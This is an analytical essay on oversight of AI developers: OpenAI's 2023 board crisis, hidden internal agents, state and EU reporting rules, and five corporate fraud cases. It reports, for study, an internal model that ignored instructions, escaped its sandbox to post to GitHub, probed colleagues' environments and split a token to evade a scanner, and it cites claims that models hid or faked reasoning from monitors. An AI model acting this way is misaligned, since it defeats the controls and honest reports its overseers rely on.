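When Altman returned, he agreed to an investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out for the new board and finished in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal, that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the decision had not come from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its research. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, cited that finding when Toner gave her interview two months later.

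This answers people who believe that the directors had discovered a dangerous model. It is a weaker reply to Toner, who complained that Altman had misinformed the board about safety procedures. A board can be misinformed about the review of a safe model, and Campbell's evidence about India describes something close to that. A finding that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal also does not mean that all his statements were true.

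OpenAI never published a written report of the investigation, and The New Yorker reported in 2026 that none existed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the lawyers examined the DSB's approvals or what they concluded about them. Altman recalled that the directors who joined later had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. Zilis told the court that her greatest concern about the affair was the failure to tell the public what had happened.

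On 18 May 2026 the jury found for Altman and OpenAI because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, had expired. The jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors in 2022 or 2023, so the verdict neither supports the allegations nor clears him of them.

### One source of information

McCauley told the court that the directors' "primary way" of overseeing the company was in doubt, because they could not trust the information that reached them. Most of that information came through Altman, who ran the company, reported on it to the board and sat on the board himself. The outside directors had other jobs and learned about OpenAI mainly from what he or his colleagues presented to them.

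That arrangement was normal, since most boards hear about their companies from the chief executive. But when one person is the only source, directors cannot tell that person's accurate reports from mistakes, omissions or lies. If the allegation is true, one inaccurate sentence from Altman in a meeting was enough to leave the board misinformed about GPT-4, without any forged documents or silenced witnesses, and the directors would have kept believing it if Toner had not asked for the papers.

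In each dispute, somebody else at OpenAI could have given the directors the correct answer. The DSB knew what it had approved, Kwon knew what his department had advised, and the staff preparing ChatGPT knew when it would go live. None of them was responsible for telling the board, and the directors did not routinely receive the documents. If the DSB had sent the directors its decisions every month, they would have seen only one of the three approvals Altman had described.

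That list would not have revealed the test in India, because the DSB had made no decision about it. To find a test that skipped the review, the directors would have had to compare that list with a second one, which showed every place where GPT-4 was running and was drawn up by someone who did not depend on the DSB or on Altman.

A chief executive can also mislead directors about each other. According to TechCrunch's report, Altman lied to one director by suggesting that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Toner has made a similar accusation, and says the lying took place in October 2023, after she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. Directors can expose a lie like this by talking to each other, but they have to do so without the chief executive in the room.

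The other possible source was the staff, several of whom knew about the incidents. Directors eventually heard from some of them, but Toner said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time also discouraged former employees from criticising the company. Murati, one of the most senior people at OpenAI, first took her complaints about Altman to Altman himself.

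### Why this was not a hidden agent project

None of these disputes involved an autonomous agent that someone at OpenAI was hiding from the board. ChatGPT was a chatbot that anyone could try on the day of its release, and the Startup Fund was a financial arrangement. The directors knew that GPT-4 existed but allegedly lacked accurate information about which features the DSB had approved and where Microsoft was using the model. If Altman knew that two of the approvals did not exist, the episode would resemble Case C, although the false description concerned the model's safety review rather than its capabilities.

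Q* comes closest to being a secret project, but only in an unconfirmed account, and even in that account researchers told the board about their work.

A hidden agent would have been harder for these directors to find. They learned of ChatGPT because it was released to the public, and the test in India involved a second company and its customers. An agent used only inside OpenAI would have had no outside users and no launch for the DSB to review. The directors could only have asked, as they did about GPT-4, whether Altman's account matched the documents, and they would have needed some reason to ask.

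### A board that knows but cannot act

By 16 November 2023 the directors had their evidence and a majority. Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day and gave almost no reasons.

The staff turned against the directors within days. McCauley testified that she had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Murati and other executives said they would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of its 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

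Many of the employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Their letter, though, criticized the way the board had acted, and Murati made the same criticism under oath. They were probably motivated by both the money and the board's conduct. If the directors had explained the dismissal fully on the first day, they might have kept some of the staff, but they were less likely to have kept enough of them, given the share sale and Microsoft's offer.

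Explaining the dismissal by publishing the evidence would also have exposed Murati as a source while she was running the company, because much of it consisted of screenshots from her. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She complained that Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had helped bring about the dismissal.

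The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but the company could not run without its staff, its executives and Microsoft, all of whom wanted him back. A board that discovered a hidden agent could face the same problem. If the engineers who understood the agent were loyal to the executive who had ordered it, the board could dismiss the executive and still have no one willing to switch the agent off.

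Such a board would do better to start with a smaller step than dismissal, such as suspending the agent and having outside investigators copy the records. Fewer employees would fear for their jobs or shares, and the directors would have evidence from someone other than a frightened colleague before they had to justify a larger step. The old board had commissioned no such inquiry before it dismissed Altman. The directors who replaced it created the Safety and Security Committee (Nover, *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*). The committee can take a smaller step of this kind by delaying a release, but only if it hears about the release.

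## Models used only inside the company, and what regulators are told about them

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, but a company may use a model on its own work for months before releasing it, and may never release some models. By several accounts, no customer could use the strongest models at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

### Ahead of the released models

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. OpenAI did not disclose until 20 July that the same model had been getting around its restrictions. The disclosure came in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods.

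In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to submit results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, but after an hour it found a flaw and posted the results. Earlier models had given up at that stage.

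OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs, and built a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it rated the ones they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing environments. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by July it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks.

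The account is unusually detailed for a developer describing its own internal use, but OpenAI chose the incidents, rated the misses itself and published no counts. It was also late, as at least ten weeks had passed since the GitHub posting, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, published that month.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading reasoning for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only,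 and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

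Neither reply, as Mills reports it, disputes that the internal models are much stronger. The companies have also demonstrated some of these models' abilities. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. The claim that nobody can control the models rests more heavily on anonymous sources, some of whom want training to stop. But OpenAI wrote in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable.

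### What a release brings to light

Developers that kept their strongest models internal would avoid scrutiny from users, reporters and researchers, and much of the legal paperwork. In California, a large developer must publish a report with each new frontier model it releases, summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. In the EU, the developer of a powerful model must give regulators a detailed report when it puts the model on the market. Neither rule requires a report on a new model that a company uses only internally.

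Kwon and Casper compare what regulators are told about internal AI models with what they are told in other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. Drug companies must send detailed trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing, long before they can sell the drug.

OpenAI's long-horizon model left evidence outside the company, but only because it had escaped. OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub submission, but by then several people competing on the benchmark had seen the idea and used it. Six later record-setting entries cite the submission. The competitors could see the model's work, but the public learned from OpenAI how the model had got it onto GitHub. An agent that stayed within its permissions would not leave even this evidence.

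### Three gaps

In January 2026 Kwon and Casper examined the EU, California and New York rules and a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps: unclear scope, compliance checks tied to fixed moments, and regulators who know only what companies send them. All three would matter in the opening example, where six engineers run a model in a loop every night to make the next training run cheaper.

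It is unclear which internal uses the laws cover, because internal use has no obvious starting point. California and New York require a developer to explain how it reviews the risks before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The company decides whether to judge this by the number of users or by how much it relies on the result. Six engineers would not be extensive use by the first measure, but they might be by the second if the next training run depends on what the agent finds. The Senate bill would not stop the project either, because its ban covers only models that a developer releases outside its own custody.

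The gap over timing arises because internal systems keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be very different, although the company judged each change too small to report. In the engineers' case, safety reviewers might have assessed the model when it only answered questions. The engineers could then add the loop, the login to the code repository and the cloud account one at a time over several months, without ever creating a new model to assess.

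The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, deals with this better because it lists access to additional tools among the changes that can require an updated report. But the developer still decides whether a change matters enough to require one, and a team that wanted to avoid another review could describe every change as minor.

Regulators' lack of information is the hardest gap to close. Under the Senate bill, officials could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know that the developer was covered, which may depend on facts that only the developer has. This circular problem probably matters less for the largest companies, such as OpenAI, because regulators already know they exist and can write to them. But regulators don't know which project to ask about. If an unsanctioned team ran the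 project (Case A), the company might answer even a precise question sincerely but wrongly.

### What each law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the only one of the state laws in effect in July 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

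These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Each developer summarises the assessments it has carried out, but the law does not require it to list its internal systems or submit the test results behind the summary.

SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Most categories of incident require actual harm, such as death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, and forbids large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements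 are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Lawmakers had considered a stronger bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some incident categories to actual harm, and added the exception for good faith. According to Transformer, an earlier version would have made the internal-use reports public, but lawmakers dropped this after fierce opposition from companies. The reports now go to an office where one AI science adviser reviews them.

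New York's RAISE Act will impose very similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to enforce it, and that incident reports to this office must state whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also register every two years, so the office will know which companies the law covers, but not which systems they run. Its most useful power may be writing rules, which could specify what a summary must contain.

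The position in the EU is less certain. Drawing on an analysis by Matteo Pistillo, Kwon and Casper think the AI Act covers a good deal of internal use, but they note that its key boundaries remain untested. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying the system for the company's "own use". Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, a general-purpose model built into such a system should count as being on the market. An agent is a model connected to other software, so most working agents would bring their models within the Act in this way.

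Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company develops and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this covers systems built for science, such as models that safety researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. They think it should not cover an agent that speeds up work on a commercial product.

Developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But for a model used only internally, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. Since August 2026, Article 101 of the Act has allowed the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model for breaking the rules, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request.

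The New York deadlines below come from Kwon and Casper. The penalties come from a summary of the amending bill that BillTrack50 published before the governor signed the bill.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular report on internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Summary of risk assessments every three months | None specific to internal use; a high-level safety framework |
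| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Depends on the incident |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

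A $1 million penalty in California is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the state counts as a large developer. The EU maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million. A developer that expected to get months ahead of its rivals could treat the California penalty as a minor cost, though a lawsuit by the state might do more damage than the fine.

### A filing that calls the agent "evaluation infrastructure"

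Suppose the engineers' company sends California this summary: "Internal use this quarter included evaluation infrastructure for training research. Staff supervise the system, and we found no material catastrophic risk." The agent does evaluate cheaper ways of training by testing them and scoring the results, but it also rewrites the training code and starts new runs at night, when nobody is watching. This is a Case C, a project officially recorded under a false description.

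The phrase "evaluation infrastructure" is probably vague rather than false, since it describes part of what the agent does. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, but not poor project descriptions in general. California's attorney general would have to argue that the phrase made the risk look smaller than it was.

The claim that staff supervise the system is easier to challenge. It concerns how the company manages risk, and it is false, because staff do not supervise the system for most of the night. It is also likely to be material, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by a model with "no meaningful human oversight".

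The company might then rely on the good-faith exception. A compliance officer who copied the project leader's description, with no reason to doubt it, made the statement in good faith, even though the project leader did not act in good faith. SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts when one employee has misled another, so a court would have to decide. The defence would be much weaker if the chief executive had ordered the project and approved the filing.

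The engineers' company might face less risk if it didn't mention the agent at all. If nobody had assessed the agent's risks, the company would have no assessment to summarise and would make no false statement for the state to penalise. The state could still seek a penalty if the company's own framework required an assessment, but it would first have to learn that the agent existed. SB 53 therefore makes it riskier to describe a project falsely than never to assess it, which works against finding hidden projects.

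The adviser who reads the summary cannot check it. Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in either state's law, and according to Transformer, the adviser can only respond to an alarming report by writing to the attorney general. If the attorney general sued, the state could demand the agent's logs. But the summary gives nobody a reason to sue, so an employee would probably have to report a violation first. SB 53 protects some employees who do so.

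From January, the same filing in New York would raise much the same questions, because the two laws have nearly identical wording on internal use. The new office could make the answers clearer by requiring each summary to list every system that could change code or spend money without approval. A filing that left out the engineers' agent would then be incomplete, whatever the company called the agent.

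In the EU, the label resembles an attempt to claim the research exemption. That attempt should fail, because the exemption covers only systems whose sole purpose is scientific research, and the agent's purpose is to make a commercial model cheaper to train. The company would have a better argument if the agent ran only in San Francisco. Kwon and Casper describe the Act as covering internal use within the EU, and the engineers might not have put anything into service there.

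But the company also sells the model inside this agent. If it sells the model in Europe and regulators class the model as posing systemic risk, the company has already filed a detailed report on it. The loop and the logins are additional tools, so the company would have to consider whether they changed the model's capabilities enough to require an update. If it decided they had not, the Commission would probably never see the words "evaluation infrastructure" unless it asked about internal use. If it did ask and the company gave that answer, the vague wording would protect the company less, because Article 101 covers incomplete replies as well as false ones.

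### Alleged breaches

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour. The group said that OpenAI's own framework required these safeguards for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and did not believe that this one could.

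The dispute is about how to read a sentence in the framework, and it does not establish that OpenAI hid anything. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model. Nobody outside the government could make a similar complaint about a quarterly summary of internal use, because California keeps those summaries confidential. "There's no way to know from the outside," Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Transformer. So a lack of public accusations about the summaries is not evidence that they are accurate.

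Some of the most serious events may not have been reportable. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, Mackenzie Arnold, who follows AI law, wrote on Twitter that the attack seemingly did not qualify under the California, New York or Illinois laws. The episodes in OpenAI's July disclosure are borderline too. In one of them, the model split an access token into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it. That looks like deceiving the developer to get around its controls. But the model told the user what it was doing, and OpenAI could argue that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

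### The case against wider duties

Developers can point out that OpenAI paused its long-horizon model without any legal duty. It lost the use of a system its researchers valued, and it published embarrassing details. A company that depends on its own models has good reasons to keep them under control. The pause is fair evidence that regulators don't need to order every one. It is less relevant to hidden projects, because the reporting duty is meant to catch companies that don't disclose their failures voluntarily.

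Broad duties also cost companies money, and vague ones cost more, because a company that doesn't know what the law covers has to prepare for everything it might cover. Hochul objected that the first text of the RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature agreed to changes. The government would also have to spend more, because checking developers' claims would take secure facilities and specialist staff, as Kwon and Casper note, and California has only one adviser.

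SB 53 gives trade secrets some protection by exempting internal-use reports from public-records requests and limiting access to officials who need them. The remaining danger is theft. A file describing the most capable unreleased models at every large developer would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, and a small state office might not protect it as well as the developers protect their own systems. Short summaries reduce that danger but make false claims harder to spot.

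The most serious objection is that research is hard to define. An engineer may try a new agent for an afternoon and find by the end of the week that the whole team relies on it. If every trial counted as a deployment, researchers would spend their time on forms and run fewer experiments, including safety experiments. If research were exempt, the engineers' agent would be exempt under almost any ordinary definition, since it does research on training.

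Kwon and Casper suggest two alternatives to the definition. Regulators could set a threshold for the total computing power an internal system uses, which would be hard to manipulate but might not match the risk. An agent that spends $50,000 a month could fall well below a limit designed for a company's largest systems. Regulators could instead base the duty on what a system does, such as reaching sensitive infrastructure or running with reduced safeguards. That would cover the agent, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of it.

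A workable compromise would be to exempt experiments until somebody grants the system a login, code permissions or a budget, which is also when safety reviewers should get their automatic notice. From then on, the company would list the system in its quarterly report, with the access it holds and whether a person approves its actions. This should be little extra work for a company that already tracks who can reach its systems, and the list would reveal little about how it trains its models. A dishonest company could still leave an agent off, but investigators could prove that omission more easily than they could prove that a description such as "evaluation infrastructure" was misleading, because the systems that issue logins and pay for computing keep their own records.

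## How five corporate deceptions were hidden and what exposed them

A regulator that relies only on what a company tells it can stay misinformed for years, even in industries with much stricter rules than AI. Volkswagen, Boeing, Theranos, Uber and Wirecard all gave false information to somebody entitled to the truth. None of them was hiding an AI agent, but prosecutors, courts or official inquiries have examined all five cases. The evidence is therefore stronger than it is for Dragonfly or OpenAI's board, and it shows fairly precisely which check failed and what eventually exposed each deception.

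### Volkswagen

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its application includes its own test results and a description of every device that changes how the emissions controls work. California's Air Resources Board issues a separate certificate. In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, and supervisors realised the engine could not both meet new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. Engineers working under them wrote software to cheat the test, as the company admitted in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*.

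Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. The software recognised the sequence and kept the car within the emissions limits during the test. On the road it turned the emissions controls down, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

Some engineers objected early. In May 2006 one warned colleagues by email that the software, an idea borrowed from Audi, served only to beat the test and that they could not use it as it stood. That autumn, others took their objections to a supervisor in charge of engine development, who told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

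In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They used a document to explain this to two senior supervisors, one of whom was responsible for quality management and product safety, and both told them to destroy it. A supervisor responsible for the internal check most likely to catch the software had helped to conceal it. The engineers then made the software better at recognising a test by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement to the cars.

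In March 2014 Volkswagen learned that researchers at West Virginia University had tested three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two of them, both Volkswagens with the cheating software, had emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen kept up the deception for 17 months, blaming driving patterns and technical faults and offering repairs, while California's officials ran more tests and asked increasingly detailed questions. In March 2015 Audi staff assured the same officials that the group's larger diesel engines did not have the problem. California approved those engines the next day, although they contained cheating software too.

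Then the regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, company supervisors approved a script that would have kept the secret at the next meeting. The next day, an employee departed from the script and told the California regulators that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers and on the road.

By then the company had been selling the cars for about six years. It had sold roughly 590,000 of them in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The supervisors described in the plea agreement all ranked below the management board, so the agreement does not establish what the board knew.

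An AI developer could cheat an inspection with much less engineering. Regulators learned nothing about how the cars performed on the road by testing them on rollers, and evaluators would learn just as little from a question-and-answer session about an agent loop running elsewhere in the company.

### Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing widened the range of speeds at which MCAS could operate. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decided what training American pilots would need, and more training would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group about the speed range, according to the Department of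 Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

The FAA group deleted everything about MCAS from the final version of its report in July 2017. Pilots' manuals and training materials at U.S. airlines then left out MCAS too, according to an official account quoted in The Gate's *Boeing Charged With 737 Max Airplane Fraud Conspiracy*. The group learned about the wider speed range only after a Lion Air 737 MAX dived into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

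The FAA already had the correct information. Other Boeing employees had described the wider range to a different group of officials, who judged whether the aircraft was safe to fly. If the two groups of officials had compared what Boeing told them, they would have noticed the difference without new evidence or a confession.

It is less clear who lied. Boeing attributed the case to "two former Boeing employees", Inside Defense reported. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers kept him uninformed about MCAS. Relatives of the victims called the facts agreed by Boeing and the government "limited" and offered the court a longer version in their *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024). A company can evidently admit to deceiving a regulator without settling which of its staff knew the truth.

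Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation, and in return prosecutors put the charge on hold. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021), and most of the rest went to airlines. The Department of Justice later determined that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme for preventing fraud.

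Boeing's directors might have been another check. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue them over claims that the board had no committee for aircraft safety and had not asked management for regular reports on it. Such reports would probably not have covered two pilots' conversations with one FAA group, but the directors could have asked which features had changed since Boeing last described them to a regulator. A board could ask the same question about an AI system that began by answering questions and later acquired a login and a budget.

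### Theranos

Theranos claimed that it could run fast, accurate blood tests on a drop from a fingertip. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003, and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani later became its president. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion on their appeals, reprinted in an *Appendix* (2026) on the Supreme Court's website, describes how they misled investors. Theranos had developed 300 small-sample tests, but its own device, the Edison, only ever ran 12 of them for patients. Theranos ran others on machines bought from other manufacturers, but told investors that it used only its own.

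Staff showed important visitors a Theranos device that appeared to be testing their blood. In fact the device was running what employees called a "null protocol", while staff tested some of the samples on another company's machine. Holmes also added the logos of Pfizer and two other drug companies to favourable reports about the technology, and told the pharmacy chain Walgreens that the reports were the drug companies' own validation. Representatives of those companies testified that the companies had not validated the technology.

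Investors could have discovered this by asking Pfizer. Its representative testified that Theranos had given evasive answers to technical questions and that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. Pfizer had checked the technology for its own purposes and decided not to pursue it, but it had no duty to warn people who invested years later.

Federal rules require laboratories to do proficiency testing, which Mark Pandori, a director of the Theranos laboratory, described as a neutral way to find out how good a test is. Theranos ran some patients' samples on its own device, the Edison, but did its proficiency testing on other manufacturers' machines, so the official results did not measure the Edison's accuracy. Erika Cheung, who ran daily quality checks on the Edison, estimated that about one in four failed. Employees reported such problems to Holmes and Balwani, who dismissed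 their reports or blamed something other than the device.

Another young employee, Tyler Shultz, took his doubts to his grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the board, but his grandfather did not believe him. James Mattis, a retired general and another director, testified that he had not known about the other manufacturers' machines. Tyler Shultz eventually became a source for John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal, and Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories.

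Carreyrou's first article and an unannounced inspection by that agency both came in late 2015, about five years after the fraud began, according to prosecutors. The inspectors concluded that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". A new laboratory director later reviewed two years of the Edison's data and found the device unsuitable for clinical use. Theranos cancelled every patient result from the Edison.

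A jury convicted Holmes on four charges of defrauding investors, acquitted her on the charges concerning patients, and could not agree on three others. Another jury convicted Balwani on all 12 charges. Holmes had argued that an incompetent director hid the laboratory's problems from her. Her acquittals are a reason not to treat every failure at Theranos as part of one plan she directed.

### Uber

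In 2014 a hacker stole data on tens of thousands of Uber drivers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, began investigating how the company protected its data. Uber hired Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, as its chief security officer. On 4 November 2016 he testified to the FTC about Uber's security. Ten days later he received an email from hackers who had broken into Uber by the same method used in 2014, this time taking the names and driver's licence numbers of some 600,000 people.

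The trial judge's order and Judge Margaret McKeown's appeal opinion, both in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), describe what Sullivan did next. He told a member of his staff, "This can't get out." He asked how the theft could fit into Uber's bug bounty programme, which paid outsiders who reported security flaws instead of exploiting them. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, ten times the programme's usual maximum. In return, they signed an agreement that described the break-in as research and stated that they had taken no data. When Craig Clark, a company lawyer, pointed out that this was incorrect, Sullivan replied that the wording would stay.

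So other people at Uber knew. The response team's running log of the incident included a comment that the news might "play very badly" given what Uber had told the FTC. Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell Uber's general counsel, but he assured other employees that he had. He also approved statements to the FTC that the company's stored data was encrypted, though he knew some of it was not.

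The secret lasted about a year. In autumn 2017 Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick, and the new management began asking questions. Sullivan told Khosrowshahi that the hackers had downloaded nothing. According to the Department of Justice, he also lied to the outside lawyers investigating the breach. Khosrowshahi learned the truth anyway, fired Sullivan and made the breach public in November.

Sullivan's lawyers argued that other executives knew about the breach and were responsible for not reporting it. In October 2022, the jury rejected this argument and convicted him of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, the hack itself (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Uber's former security chief convicted of data hack coverup*, 2022). The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and fined him $50,000, but warned that the next person in a similar case would go to prison.

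On appeal, Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The judges did not decide that point. Uber had such a duty, and they found no reasonable chance that the jury had convicted him without concluding that he had made Uber break it. They also held that a later contract could not make the break-in legal. In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Sauer, Duva and Laing (2026) urged the Supreme Court to leave the conviction alone. The Court declined to review the case in June, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

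An employee at an AI developer could face the same obstruction charge, but only if a federal proceeding was already under way and the employee knew about it. Calling an agent "evaluation infrastructure" in a quarterly summary to California would not meet that requirement, but using the phrase to mislead a federal agency already investigating the company's agents might.

### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that reported large profits from business handled by partner firms, mostly in Asia. It said €1.9 billion of the proceeds sat in accounts run by a trustee, most recently at two banks in the Philippines. Auditors normally check a bank balance by asking the bank directly. EY, which approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade, reportedly relied for several years on documents from the company and the trustee instead.

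Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, acted against Wirecard's critics. In early 2019 the Financial Times published allegations from inside Wirecard's Singapore office that staff had falsified accounts. BaFin responded by banning investors for two months from betting that the share price would fall, and it later filed a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists. It had some reason to be suspicious, because people who bet against a company profit from bad news about it. But the allegations could still be true, and they concerned accounts that an investigator could check.

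After more articles, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another firm, KPMG, for a special audit. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify the partner business. That June the Philippine banks said Wirecard was not their customer and the documents showing the balances were false. EY refused to approve the accounts. Wirecard admitted the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later. Prosecutors date the false accounts to 2015, so the deception lasted about five years. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, has denied taking part in it.

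### What the cases have in common

| Case | People misled | Method | Check that failed | What exposed it | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | EPA, California's regulator, customers | Software that recognised the official test | Laboratory testing; the company's product-safety staff | Road tests, then an employee who disobeyed orders | About 6 years from the first sales |
| Boeing | FAA group that set pilot training | False account of when MCAS could operate | The group's own evaluation | A fatal crash | At least 15 months |
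| Theranos | Investors, directors, patients, inspectors | Staged demonstrations; other makers' machines | Proficiency testing | Junior staff, a reporter, an unannounced inspection | About 5 years |
| Uber | FTC, the general counsel, the new chief executive | Payment to hackers recorded as a reward | The FTC's investigation; review by the general counsel | Questions from new management | About 1 year |
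| Wirecard | Auditors, BaFin, investors | False bank documents | Direct confirmation from the banks | Press reports, a special audit, the banks' replies | About 5 years |

The failed checks all depended on evidence from the people running the deception. OpenAI's directors had this problem because most of what they knew about the company came through Altman. The EPA's test was the closest to independent, since officials could run it themselves, but Volkswagen knew in advance exactly what it involved. An inspection is only independent if the company controls neither the evidence nor the conditions in which inspectors collect it.

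Exposure usually began with someone who did not depend on that evidence, such as a researcher driving the car or a bank searching its own customer list. Khosrowshahi worked inside Uber, but he had taken no part in the cover-up and had no reason to protect it. So if a board suspects a hidden agent, an investigator's independence from the project matters more than whether they come from outside the company.

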